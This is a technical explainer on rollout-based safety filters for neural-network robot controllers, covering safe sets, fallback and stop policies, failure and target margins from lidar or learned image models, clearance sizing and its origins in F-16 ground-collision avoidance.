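# Rollout-based safety filters for learned robot controllers: simulating ahead, falling back to a stop, and defining margins

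## What a rollout-based safety filter does and the terms it needs

A safety filter is software that checks each command from a robot's controller before it reaches the motors and replaces the command if it could lead to an accident. Engineers want these filters most for controllers they cannot verify directly, such as neural networks trained by trial and error. A rollout-based safety filter checks a command by simulating the robot carrying it out and then trying to come to a safe stop. If the simulated robot stops without hitting anything, the real robot may execute the command.

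Suppose a small wheeled robot, controlled by a neural network, is rolling at 1 metre per second straight towards a wall 65 centimetres away. Its motors can raise or lower its speed by at most 1 metre per second each second, and the network outputs a new command every tenth of a second. If the next command is full acceleration, then one step later the robot would be 54.5 centimetres from the wall, moving at 1.1 metres per second, and would need 60.5 centimetres to stop. The filter has to block this command, even though the robot would not hit the wall during that step. A command to hold the speed constant could pass, because it would leave the robot 55 centimetres from the wall with a stopping distance of 50.

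### Why "not in collision" is weaker than "safe"

The *state* is a set of variables that is enough to predict what happens next. It covers both the robot and its surroundings, so here it includes speed and distance to the wall. An *action* is what the robot can set anew at each control step. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated car whose actions are two numbers, the torques on its left and right wheels. A *policy* is a rule that turns states into actions. The *task policy* chooses actions to carry out the task, and the filter checks those actions (many papers use the term "nominal policy").

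The *failure set* contains the states that must never occur, such as a collision or a fall. A state outside this set can still be unsafe. The review *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The drone has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the collision.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) calculates the exact boundary for the robot and the wall, assuming a vehicle that moves in a straight line with a maximum acceleration of 1 in either direction. Braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/2, so the highest safe speed at distance d from the wall is √(2d). At 50 centimetres, that is 1 metre per second. A robot doing 1.2 metres per second there will hit the wall about half a second later, at roughly 0.66 metres per second, even under full braking. A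 collision detector would detect nothing during that half second. Because of the square root, a robot needs four times the distance to travel safely at twice the speed.

Whether a state is safe or doomed therefore depends on the future, with no time limit, since a robot usually runs for longer than any simulation can cover. Control theorists deal with this through *controlled invariance*. A set of states is controlled invariant if some policy can keep the state inside it for ever. A *safe set* is a controlled-invariant set that contains no failure state. For the robot and the wall, the states with v ≤ √(2d) form such a set, because a robot that starts inside it and brakes fully stays inside it. It is also the largest such set, called the *maximal safe set*, because a robot that starts outside it will hit the wall whatever it does.

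Small safe sets are easy to find. Among fixed obstacles, the states in which the robot stands still without touching anything form one, and the policy that keeps the robot there is to do nothing. Hsu and his co-authors note that a robot that never left this set would not satisfy some customers. The set is very useful in an emergency, though, and a rollout-based filter uses it as a *terminal safe set*, a set of states in which the robot can stay safe forever and which a simulation can aim for. Some machines cannot stand still. Hobbs and colleagues note that designers can instead use circular loiter paths for fixed-wing aircraft and a set of safe orbits for spacecraft.

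Once a simulated robot reaches the terminal safe set without a failure, the simulation can stop, so a finite simulation is enough to check safety over unlimited time. The simulated run is a *rollout*, and its *horizon* is the number of control steps it covers. The *fallback policy* ("backup policy" in many papers) is the controller that steers the robot in the rollout after the proposed action. A *recoverable state* is one from which the fallback policy brings the robot to the terminal safe set within the horizon, without a failure.

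If the simulation is accurate, every recoverable state is safe, but many safe states are not recoverable. With 65 centimetres of room at 1 metre per second, the robot is safe because full braking stops it in 50 centimetres. If the fallback braked at only half strength, the robot would need a full metre to stop, and the same state would not count as recoverable. A horizon of five steps would also make it unrecoverable, because full braking from that speed takes ten. In both cases the filter would reject harmless actions. A filter that rarely does this is *permissive*, and much of the work of designing one goes into making it more permissive without letting a dangerous action through.

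### Monitor, intervention and fallback

Hsu, Hu and Fisac divide every safety filter into three parts. The *monitor* checks whether a proposed action is safe. The *intervention* scheme sends the proposed action to the motors if the monitor accepts it, and otherwise sends a replacement, which may be the fallback's action or a modified version of the original. The *fallback* policy is meant to get the robot to safety, and the other two parts rely on it.

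Their general theorem about these parts needs two conditions. The monitor may accept an action only if the fallback could keep the robot safe from every state the action might lead to. And whenever the fallback's own action would pass the monitor, the intervention scheme must output an action that passes too. If the fallback passes the check when the robot is switched on, it follows step by step that a safe way out exists at every later moment, whatever the task policy proposes. The fallback need never run, since the filter only has to keep it available. The argument doesn't depend on the task, so an engineer can retrain or replace the neural network without redesigning the filter, as long as the robot and its list of failures stay the same.

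Monitors come in two main kinds: a value-based filter looks up a safety score for the state, computed or trained in advance, while a rollout-based filter simulates ahead. An exact score gives the most permissive filter possible, but the standard method computes it on a grid over all the state variables, and the computation grows exponentially with their number. At 100 grid points per variable, two variables need ten thousand cells and six need a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the limit at about six variables, but the simulated car of Oh and colleagues has at least 40 sensor readings. A neural network can learn an approximate score for such a robot, but the filter then loses its guarantee. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, a learned value-based filter allowed some violations and a rollout-based one allowed none. A rollout-based filter needs a simulator and a fallback instead of a score.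 The simulation has to finish within each control step, and its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach. But when an obstacle appears in a new place, the engineer can update the simulation without recomputing a score.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the newest survey of the field, keeps the same three parts and concentrates on value-based monitors. It follows the same divide, recommending numerical computation for systems with few variables and known equations, and learned scores for systems with many variables. The case for rollouts is strongest for systems with many variables, where computing an exact score is infeasible. The fallback can be an unverified neural network, because the monitor simulates what that particular fallback would do. If the network is bad at stopping the robot, its rollouts fail and the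 filter interrupts the task more often, but the robot does not become less safe.

### Origin in aircraft ground-collision avoidance

The idea comes from aviation, where engineers call it runtime assurance. The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which NASA, Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory developed over nearly three decades for the F-16 fighter. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dove from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

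Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the system continuously compares a predicted flight path with a terrain profile built from elevation data on board. When the two touch, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G until it is clear of the ground. According to the requirements that Hobbs and colleagues reproduce, the predicted path is that of the recovery manoeuvre. Auto GCAS thus checks whether a pull-up started now would still clear the terrain with some buffer, and it acts just before that stops being true. This is a rollout of a fallback policy, with a manoeuvre simple enough for engineers to verify beforehand and for pilots to recognise from their training.

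The developers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. They put non-interference above collision prevention because a system protects nobody once pilots switch it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do that. To find out how late the system should activate, a 1995 study had pilots fly at the ground and start an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the developers decided that an activation was not a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. The system thus had to be permissive for pilots to use it at all, and the same pressure exists wherever an operator can disable a filter that interferes.

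The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and says it moved to the F-35 in 2019 (*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*). Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy would begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers (*U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*).

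The check does not depend on who or what is flying, so a version designed for an unconscious pilot needs little change to work with an unverified neural network. Researchers extended it to learned controllers around 2019. Among the works that Oh and colleagues cite, Wabersich and Zeilinger published a predictive safety check for learning-based control in 2018, and Koller and colleagues used predictive control to keep a learning system safe while it explored in 2019. Bastani's model predictive shielding, published at a conference in 2021, is the basic version of the rollout filter for learned controllers.

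### The sign convention

To run the check, a computer needs the failure set and the terminal safe set expressed as numerical functions of the state. The *failure margin* g is negative exactly in the failure set. The *target margin* l is positive when the robot has reached the terminal safe set, where it can stay safe. These signs follow the convention in Oh and colleagues' paper.

For a wheeled robot, l can be a small speed threshold minus the current speed. It turns positive when the robot has practically stopped, and the *stop policy*, the last stage of the fallback, can then take over and hold the robot at rest. A negative l does not indicate a fault, though readers used to alarm thresholds tend to misread it that way. With a threshold of 0.01 metres per second, a robot cruising normally at 1 metre per second has l = −0.99.

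Other papers use the same letters differently. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, reverse both signs, so a positive g means failure and a negative l means the system has reached its target. They treat the outcome of a run as a cost to minimise, whereas Oh and colleagues' margins suit a score to maximise. Checking whether a paper minimises or maximises the outcome is a quick way to tell its sign convention. Wang and colleagues use l for the function that is negative in the failure set, which is called g here, and they call it the "target function".

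Mixing sign conventions is more dangerous for l than for g. If an engineer copies a reversed g into a filter that expects negative values to mean failure, the filter treats open floor as a collision and rejects every action, so someone will notice within minutes. If l is reversed, any moving robot counts as having arrived, so each rollout ends in success almost at once and the filter passes nearly every action until the robot hits the wall.

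## Defining the margin functions from sensor readings

Sensors output ranges, speeds or images, which the engineer has to turn into the failure margin g. The target margin l is usually easier to define, since for a wheeled robot it depends only on the speed.

The simulated car of Oh and colleagues is a good first case, because their formulas are short. In a task called Goal, the car drives to a fixed point inside a square wall and has to avoid four pillars. Its lidar, a sensor that measures distances all around, divides the surroundings into 16 directions. For each direction it outputs one proximity z for pillars and another for walls, where 1 means very close and 0 means far away. With a maximum range R of 3.0 metres, the distance is

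d = (1 − z)R.

Oh and colleagues take the smallest of these 32 distances, d_min, and subtract a clearance δ of 0.02 metres:

g = d_min − δ.

Suppose the highest pillar reading is 0.97 and the highest wall reading is 0.90. The pillar is then 0.03 × 3 = 0.09 metres away and the wall 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 metres. The margin g is the smaller distance minus the 0.02-metre clearance, so g = 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.07 metres. If the pillar reading rises to 0.995, the distance falls to 0.015 metres and g to −0.005 metres. The car is then in the failure set although it has not touched anything, because the clearance makes that set slightly larger than the set of real collisions.

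In a second task, Circle, the car has to follow a circle as fast as possible without crossing a square wall. Here Oh and colleagues compute g from the car's position instead of its lidar. They find the distance from the car to the nearest point on each straight piece of wall, take the smallest distance, and again subtract 2 centimetres. If a wall runs along y = 2 from x = −2 to x = 2, the nearest point has the car's x-coordinate, limited to the range −2 to 2. A car at (1.5, 1.6) is therefore 0.4 metres from the wall, and g is 0.38. This version avoids the problems of lidar beams, but it needs a map of the walls and a good estimate of the robot's position.

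### Signed distances, graded margins and several limits at once

The distance to a line is positive on both sides of it, so in the Circle task g is negative only in a strip 4 centimetres wide, 2 centimetres on each side of the wall. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and computes g every tenth of a second travels 10 centimetres between computations, so it can cross the strip without ever computing a negative g. Oh and colleagues end an episode on a negative g or any explicit collision, and the collision check covers this case.

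A *signed distance* removes the cause of the problem. It is the distance to the edge of the failure set, positive outside the set and negative inside, so a robot 8 centimetres past the wall has a value of −0.08 metres. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024), a paper on a safety filter for four-legged robots, describes signed distance as the common choice for defining failure.

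Other functions can have the right sign everywhere without measuring distance. For a round obstacle of radius r centred at the origin, a popular shortcut is x² + y² − r². Subtracting 0.02 from it gives about 2 centimetres of clearance if r is 0.5 metres, but about 0.5 centimetres if r is 2 metres.

A distance gives the filter more information than an on/off collision flag, though either can define the failure set equally well. If one rollout passes a pillar at 3 centimetres and another at 50, the flag is off in both, but the smallest g is 1 centimetre in the first and 48 in the second. An engineer who later finds that the lidar is off by 3 centimetres can tell from the log which decision was wrong. A distance can also rule out failures between simulated steps, because it cannot change by more than the robot moves. If the robot moves 10 centimetres between two steps and g is at least 5 centimetres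 at both, g was not negative anywhere in between.

Some filters also need the gradient of the margin. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) simulate several fallback policies and take the smallest margin along each rollout. They use the gradient of that value to change the task policy's command as little as possible. A flag would give no direction for the change because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

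Most robots have more limits than distance. A balancing robot must not tilt too far, and an arm must not overheat its motors. Since breaking any one limit is a failure, the engineer again takes a minimum, but first divides each margin by a scale c to remove the units:

g = min(g₁/c₁, g₂/c₂, …).

Dividing a margin by a positive scale doesn't change its sign, so the choice of scales doesn't affect the failure set. It does affect which limit counts as the tightest. For example, suppose a robot is 0.07 metres from a pillar and 1 degree below its maximum tilt. Without scaling, the minimum is 0.07, from the pillar, but if the programmer switches from degrees to radians, the tilt margin becomes 0.017 and is now the minimum. With scales of 0.5 metres and 10 degrees, the values are 0.14 for the pillar and 0.1 for the tilt, so the tilt is the tighter limit, whether the tilt and its scale are in degrees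 or radians. After scaling, g is no longer in metres, so any clearance has to be subtracted before the division.

### Traps in range readings

A real lidar sends out thin rays. Sixteen of them are 22.5 degrees apart, so at 3 metres the gap between neighbours is 2 × 3 × sin 11.25°, or about 1.17 metres. A pillar 40 centimetres across fits between two rays once its centre is more than about 1.03 metres away, and a table leg 4 centimetres thick fits once it is more than about 10 centimetres away. A ray that hits an object can also return too large a distance. If the pillar's centre is 1 metre away and midway between two rays, both rays graze its sides and return about 0.94 metres, while the nearest point of its surface is at 0.80 metres, an error of about 0.14 metres, or seven times the clearance in the Goal task.

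Oh and colleagues took their tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated environments for safe learning that offers two kinds of lidar. According to its *Objects* page, the "natural" lidar casts rays like a real one, while the "pseudo" lidar uses no rays and instead goes through all objects of one class, entering each in the bin for its direction. The default, according to the *base task* page, is the pseudo lidar with 16 bins and a range of 3 metres. These bins cover the full circle, so no object can fall in a gap between them.

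In the version of the code included in OmniSafe (2023), a library of safe-learning algorithms, the pseudo lidar measures from the robot's position to the object's position. For a pillar, that is the centre, so the measured distance is larger than the gap between the robot and the pillar's surface. A pillar has a default radius of 0.2 metres in *engine.py*, the main file of the older Safety Gym on which Safety Gymnasium builds. Suppose the car's body extends 0.15 metres from its centre. The car and pillar then touch when their centres are 0.35 metres apart, where z is about 0.88 and the formula gives g = 0.33. The reading of 0.97 from the example above could not occur, because the car's centre would have to be inside the pillar.

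Such a lidar measures to the pillar's centre, so δ has to include 20 centimetres for the pillar, 15 for the car and 2 for clearance, or 37 centimetres in total. If Oh and colleagues kept the default lidar and pillar size, their g stays positive in every pillar collision and only the explicit collision check can detect one. Copying the formula without that check would leave a robot unprotected from pillars. Measuring to the centre doesn't work for long walls, because a robot touching the end of a 4-metre wall is 2 metres from its middle. The natural lidar measures to surfaces, but in *engine.py* its rays start at the robot's centre, so δ still has to include the robot's 15 centimetres.

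The meaning of the reading also varies. In OmniSafe's code, the reading rises as an object gets closer, but the formula in Safety Gymnasium's documentation is distance divided by maximum range, which falls as the object gets closer. If the user sets no maximum range, the reading decays exponentially with distance. The natural lidar returns the distance in metres. The table shows the distance that d = (1 − z)R gives in each case for an object 9 centimetres away.

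| Output of the lidar | Reading at 0.09 m | Distance from (1 − z)R |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, 1 − D/R | 0.97 | 0.09 m |
| Fraction of range, D/R | 0.03 | 2.91 m |
| Exponential, e^(−D) | 0.91 | 0.26 m |
| Distance in metres | 0.09 | 2.73 m |

Three of the four results are too large, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simple test is to drive the robot slowly towards a box and compare the computed distance with one measured by tape.

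Readings also saturate. Objects 3 metres and 30 metres away both give z = 0, so d never exceeds 3 metres. This is a correct lower bound on the distance, but it limits how fast the robot can safely move. A robot with the brakes from the earlier wall example cannot stop within 3 metres if it is moving faster than about 2.4 metres per second. A more serious problem is that a failed lidar that outputs zeros gives the same readings as an empty hall, so the filter needs a separate check that the sensor is working. The natural lidar returns −1 when it detects nothing. A program that treats this as a distance will compute a collision in an empty room, but this error is at least noticeable.

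Each lidar in Safety Gymnasium detects only one class of object, so the minimum covers only the classes whose lidars the engineer includes. If someone later adds vases to the room, g will not account for them until it includes the vase lidar.

### Computing g where the robot has not been

A collision alarm evaluates g only at the robot's current position, but a rollout must evaluate it at every simulated position, where the sensor has not yet taken a reading. Oh and colleagues avoid this problem by working entirely in simulation, where the simulator can produce new readings wherever the car goes. Doing the same for a real robot would require a model of the room that includes recent changes, such as moved furniture.

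A crude lower bound on g at a future position needs no model. Since a distance cannot shrink by more than the robot moves, the future g is at least the present g minus the displacement. But this bound ignores direction. A robot driving alongside a wall 30 centimetres away has a g of 28 centimetres, so the bound would reject any rollout longer than that, even though the robot never gets closer to the wall.

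The usual solution is to turn the scan into a map. If the robot is at the origin, facing along the x-axis, and the forward beam returns 1 metre, there is an obstacle at (1, 0). When a rollout reaches (0.5, 0.3), the distance to that obstacle is √(0.5² + 0.3²), or 0.58 metres. Repeating this for every beam and taking the minimum gives d_min at any simulated position. The pseudo lidar is a poor basis for such a map because OmniSafe's code also adds a weaker reading for each object to the neighbouring bins. A pillar with z = 0.97 in the middle of its bin adds 0.485 to the bin on each side, so the map would show two nonexistent pillars at about 1.5 metres. These extra readings don't affect the minimum at the robot's present position, because a weaker reading never gives the smallest distance.

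Obstacle points alone are not enough, because an area without points may be one that no ray reached. A safer map marks each cell of the floor as free, occupied or unknown, and g is the distance to the nearest occupied or unknown cell. The space behind a pillar then counts as a failure until the robot has scanned it. With 16 rays, the free space would be 16 thin spokes, and the robot could not move. With one ray per degree, neighbouring rays are 5 centimetres apart at 3 metres, so cells of about that size leave no large gaps.

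Kim and colleagues define their margin using a set of safe positions, which they rebuild at every sensor update, for example from lidar detections and an occupancy map. They evaluate all rollouts against this set until the next update. They tested the method on a wheeled robot among walking pedestrians and on a quadrotor among virtual moving obstacles. For moving obstacles, the margin depends on time as well as position, so two seconds into a rollout, the filter measures the distance to a pedestrian's predicted position at that time.

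Their analysis assumes that the map already allows for sensing errors, and they leave building such a map to others. They also point out that a new observation can change an area on the map from free to occupied, so a rollout that passed against the old map may fail against the new one. This can break the argument that a safe way out always exists once the filter has found one. The argument holds in a fixed room with a correct map, where new observations can only add free space. When people and doors move, it holds only as far as the predictions of their movement are correct.

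Lin and colleagues avoid predicting scans. They feed the current lidar scan into a neural network that outputs a safety score, and their filter worked on a real four-legged robot in places it had no map of. Their filter is value-based, so instead of computing g at future positions, it relies on the network having learned the right score for scans like the current one.

### How much clearance to subtract

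The 2 centimetres in Oh and colleagues' formula suit a simulator, where readings are exact and immediate. For real machines, the best-known method of sizing a clearance comes from industrial robotics. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 of 2016, whose content went into the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218, defines a *protective separation distance*, the distance between a moving robot and a person below which the robot has to stop. It is the sum of six terms, some of which a rollout-based filter already covers.

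| Term | In a rollout-based filter |
|---|---|
| Distance the person covers until the robot has stopped | Enlarge the person's outline as simulated time passes |
| Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | Partly in the rollout, which first carries out the proposed action; the rest goes into δ |
| Distance the robot covers while braking | In the rollout |
| Distance a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | Goes into δ |
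| Error in the person's measured position | Goes into δ |
| Error in the robot's own position | Goes into δ |

Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and another second to brake. If the person's speed isn't measured, the specification sets it at 1.6 metres per second towards the robot. The person can then cover 1.76 metres in the 1.1 seconds, and the robot covers 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 metres. With 4 centimetres for the two position errors, the separation distance is 2.40 metres plus the intrusion term. Almost three quarters of the 2.40 metres comes from the person's movement. Putting the full 2.40 metres into δ would count the braking distance twice, because the rollout already simulates the braking. It is better to grow the person's outline by 16 centimetres for every tenth of a second of simulated time. The robot can then pass behind someone it would otherwise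 have to stop for, provided that the rollout ends before the growing outline reaches the robot.

Among fixed obstacles the sum is much smaller. Suppose the lidar can be wrong by 3 centimetres and the robot's position estimate by 1. If the scan is 50 milliseconds old when the filter uses it, the robot is 5 centimetres closer to the wall than the scan shows. If the rollout computes g every 10 centimetres of travel, the margin between two computed points can be up to 5 centimetres lower than at either of them. These add up to 14 centimetres, plus the robot's own extent if the lidar measures from its centre. Errors in the simulated motion need a separate allowance.

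The terms for the delay and the spacing between values both grow with speed, and at 1 metre per second they account for 10 of the 14 centimetres. A fixed δ of 14 centimetres would therefore be larger than necessary when the robot moves slowly through a doorway. Since speed is part of the state, δ can depend on it, here as 0.04 + 0.1v metres, which gives 6 centimetres at 0.2 metres per second. The engineer can reduce the delay term further by first simulating the robot forward from the time of the scan to the present.

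The sensing error is the hardest of these numbers to find. A lidar comes with a data sheet, but a neural network that detects chairs in camera images does not, and its errors depend on the chair and the viewing angle. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) measure the error with conformal prediction, a statistical method. They collect a few hundred rooms, say 400, in which they know the true position of every object. In each room they run the detector from many positions and find the smallest amount q by which they must enlarge its boxes on every side to contain all the objects every time. They then pick one of the largest of the 400 values of q. To tolerate errors in one room in ten, the simplest version of the method would pick the 361st smallest. Dixit and colleagues go slightly higher to allow for an unlucky sample of rooms, so that the one-in-ten limit holds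 with 99 per cent confidence.

It is crucial to use the worst position in each room rather than the average, because a safety filter changes where the robot goes, and an error rate measured along the old routes may not hold along the new ones. Dixit and colleagues compared their method with a version that averages over positions. In 100 new simulated rooms, the averaging version missed obstacles more often than promised at every tolerance they tried, while theirs stayed below the limit. In simulation and on a real four-legged robot among chairs, they report up to 40 per cent better safety than other methods, with only modest losses in completed tasks.

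A calibrated q can replace the guess of 3 centimetres, but it makes the filter's guarantee statistical. The guarantee holds only if new rooms resemble the ones used for calibration and nothing in them moves. The tolerance also applies per room, so at 10 per cent the detector may miss part of an obstacle in one room out of ten, and a robot that works in such a room every day will face the same error every day.

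### Margins learned from images

Some failures can't be measured as a distance. If a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end, the sweets fall out, and nobody can write a formula for that in terms of joint angles. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) learns the margin from labelled images. The method first trains a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A second, small network then maps the latent state to a margin. Training pushes this margin above a positive threshold for images people labelled as safe, and below the negative of that threshold for images of spilled sweets.

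A world model also solves the problem of missing future readings by predicting latent states for positions the robot has not reached. In principle, a rollout-based filter could evaluate the learned margin along these predictions. Nakamura and colleagues instead use them to train a value-based filter called a latent safety filter. In their experiment with a simulated car, they limited each predicted run to 25 steps to keep the model from drifting too far from its training data.

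That car drives at constant speed towards a round obstacle and can only steer, so they could compute the exact answer for comparison. Out of 250 starting states in which a collision was avoidable, the filter that had only images and the car's heading avoided it in 240, and a filter trained on the true positions avoided it in 246. When they trained the world model on data in which the car never turned right, the filter rejected states in which only a right turn would have avoided the collision.

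On the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues trained the model on 1,300 recorded runs, 150 of which were demonstrations that spilled sweets. They then filtered a deliberately bad task policy that lifted the bag by its closed end. Without the filter, the policy spilled something in about 73 per cent of 15 runs. With the filter, this fell to about 26 per cent, or 4 runs, and in 3 of those only a single sweet fell out. That rate would still be unacceptable if the bag contained something dangerous. The learned margin is not in metres, so one cannot subtract 3 centimetres from it to allow for a sensing error. Instead, they make the filter step in early, at a score of 0.3 rather than zero on the real arm.

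*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) defines a margin for robot arms that learned to grasp objects from human demonstrations. The margin is a weighted sum of three scores between 0 and 1, minus a threshold. The scores are visibility (how well the object is in the camera's view), recognisability (how closely the image resembles the demonstrations) and graspability (how near the gripper is to a good grasp). Taking the minimum of the scores instead would wrongly signal a failure just before every grasp, because the gripper always hides the object as it is about to close. A small network therefore sets the weights according to the phase of the task. With equal weights, the margin classified none of the successful runs as safe.

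Ahmed and Begum use this margin to train a score that estimates the margin's lowest future value. When the score for a proposed action is negative, TAIL-Safe adjusts the action in small steps toward a higher score. To collect examples of failure without breaking anything, they built a visual copy of the workspace from 100 photographs and ran about 500 disturbed attempts per task in it. About 40 per cent of these attempts failed.

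TAIL-Safe was tested on picking a particular sweet from a cluttered table and on moving an object to a bowl, with 200 simulated and 50 real runs per task and condition. The arm succeeded in 20 to 25 per cent of runs without TAIL-Safe and in all runs with it. On held-out simulated data, TAIL-Safe misclassified 0.84 per cent of unsafe cases as safe. A network trained only on safe and unsafe labels, rather than on a graded margin, detected danger almost as well, but its output was nearly flat in 97 per cent of unsafe cases, and following its slope led back to safety only 7 per cent of the time.

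These results hold for objects within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their positions in the demonstrations. The copy of the workspace reproduces appearance but not contact, and it predicted success for 8 per cent of the grasps that failed in reality. The paper gives an average warning time of 410 milliseconds before failure, but Ahmed and Begum's project page gives about 23 milliseconds, which is less than half of one control step on their robot. Anyone who wants to use the method would need to measure it again. "Failure" here means failing the task, so an arm that stopped and dropped nothing would count as a failure, although it would be safe for most purposes.

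More training cannot make a margin function detect a hazard that the camera images don't show. Nakamura and colleagues note that their robot's cameras don't show where the sweets are inside the bag. When they recorded demonstrations for their bad task policy, they sealed the bag from the inside, so a lift that would have emptied an open bag spilled nothing. If two situations produce the same images and only one of them is dangerous, a margin computed from those images has the same value in both. The engineer can make the margin negative for both and accept that the filter will block some harmless actions, or add a sensor that distinguishes them, such as a thermometer for a hot pan or a force sensor in the wrist for a full cup.

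## Choosing the fallback and making sure that stopping is safe

A rollout needs the failure margin g, a fallback policy that brings the robot to the terminal safe set, and a target margin l that is positive only when the robot can stay safe from then on.

### A fallback in two stages

The simulated car of Oh and colleagues has a fallback with two stages. In the first, a neural network called the safety policy steers the car away from obstacles. They trained it by trial and error to avoid failures, without regard to the task. In the second stage, the stop policy commands zero torque on both wheels. The target margin determines when the second stage begins:

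l = η − √(v_x² + v_y²).

The square root is the car's speed, and the threshold η is 0.01 metres per second. The safety policy has 100 steps to bring the car below that speed.

Oh and colleagues chose this design because of how their trained safety policy behaved. They had not trained it to stop, but near obstacles it tended to slow to a standstill or turn in place until the obstacles were out of sight. In both cases the robot's speed drops to almost zero, and the stop policy can then bring the robot to a full stop.

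Training gave the car no reason to slow down in open space, so any habit of doing so is accidental and a weak basis for a fallback. If the safety policy keeps the car moving there for all 100 steps, l never becomes positive and the filter rejects a harmless action.

Turning in place is a more serious problem, because l depends only on the speed of travel. A car that spins on the spot has l > 0, so it counts as stopped in the rollout. This is harmless for a round robot, but a long one could swing a corner into a pillar after the stop policy has taken over. The engineer can prevent this by adding a margin that limits the turning rate and taking the minimum of the two margins, as with g.

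### How far a nearly stopped robot drifts

Oh and colleagues treat a stopped car as a known terminal safe state, but l turns positive at 0.01 metres per second, when the car is still moving. Whether this is safe depends on what happens after the motors switch to zero torque.

Suppose drag decelerates the car at c times its speed. After t seconds the speed is ηe^(−ct), and the car drifts a total distance of η/c. With c = 1 per second, that is 0.01 metres. The rollout has only checked that g is not negative, so the car may have been 0.02 metres from a pillar when it began to drift. It would then stop 0.01 metres away, without touching the pillar but inside the failure set as g defines it. Without any drag, the car keeps moving at 0.01 metres per second and reaches the pillar in 2 seconds.

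Zero torque is a worse fallback on a slope. On a floor that tilts by one degree, gravity accelerates a freely rolling robot at 0.17 metres per second squared, so even with c = 1 it covers 2 centimetres in about half a second and keeps gaining speed. Zero torque is therefore a stop policy only for level floors, and a robot that works on ramps needs a brake.

On a level floor, the engineer can repair the terminal safe set by requiring enough room for the drift:

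g ≥ v/c.

While the robot coasts, g shrinks by at most v metres per second, and v/c shrinks by exactly v metres per second because the speed falls at the rate cv. So if g is at least v/c when the motors switch off, it stays at least v/c, and the robot never enters the failure set. The target margin becomes the smaller of η − v and g − v/c. A simpler and slightly stricter solution is to add η/c to the clearance. Oh and colleagues' rollout-based filter recorded no violations in their simulator without this correction, but a robot with freer wheels might drift into the failure set.

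The threshold η is a compromise between the time needed to reach it and the room needed for the drift that remains. A robot that only drag slows down, again with c = 1, needs 2.3 seconds to get from 1 metre per second to 0.1, and another 2.3 seconds to get to 0.01. A low threshold therefore uses up much of the horizon, while a threshold of 0.1 requires 10 centimetres of room for the drift. With active braking at 1 metre per second squared, slowing from 0.1 to 0.01 metres per second takes only 0.09 seconds, so a low threshold uses little of the horizon. On a real robot, η also has to be larger than the error in the measured speed. Otherwise the measured speed of a robot at rest may stay above η, for example at 0.02 metres per second, and the stop policy never takes over.

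### Two conditions for a certified fallback

Kim and colleagues give two conditions that a fallback must meet to guarantee safety without a time limit. First, the terminal set must be invariant under the fallback, so that a robot inside it stays inside. Second, the fallback must bring the robot safely into the terminal set within the horizon from anywhere in a region surrounding the set. Without this region, the filter would reject any action that takes a resting robot even slightly out of the terminal set, so the robot would be safe but could never start moving.

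The drifting car shows how a set can be reachable or invariant without being both. "Exactly at rest" is invariant on a level floor, but a robot slowed only by drag never quite reaches it. "Slower than η and not in the failure set" is easy to reach, but the robot can drift out of it. "Slower than η, with g at least v/c" is both reachable and invariant, provided the engineer adds a few millimetres to v/c so that the set doesn't touch the edge of the failure set.

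Only the set's invariance needs a proof in advance, because no finite simulation can check that the robot stays safe forever. The rollout checks at every control step whether the fallback reaches the set from the robot's current state.

Kim and colleagues also allow fallbacks without a certified terminal set. A successful rollout then shows only that the robot stays safe until the horizon ends. They accept this limit because a terminal set is hard to construct when the robot discovers obstacles as it moves. This is also why they simulate several fallbacks instead of one.

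### Stop categories and machines that fall over

Machine builders have long distinguished between ways of stopping. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control system cuts power to the motors at once | Off |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop first | Off |
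| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and can then hold it | On |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. The fallback used by Oh and colleagues resembles category 1, because the car slows down under control before the torque goes to zero. Cutting the torque immediately would resemble category 0, and a car moving at 1 metre per second with c = 1 would then roll another metre.

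Categories 0 and 1 suit machines that stay put without power, such as a wheeled robot on a level floor or an arm with brakes in its joints, but a standing humanoid collapses without power. According to *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), an emergency stop for a humanoid has to run a controller that keeps the robot balanced and brings it to a safe final posture.

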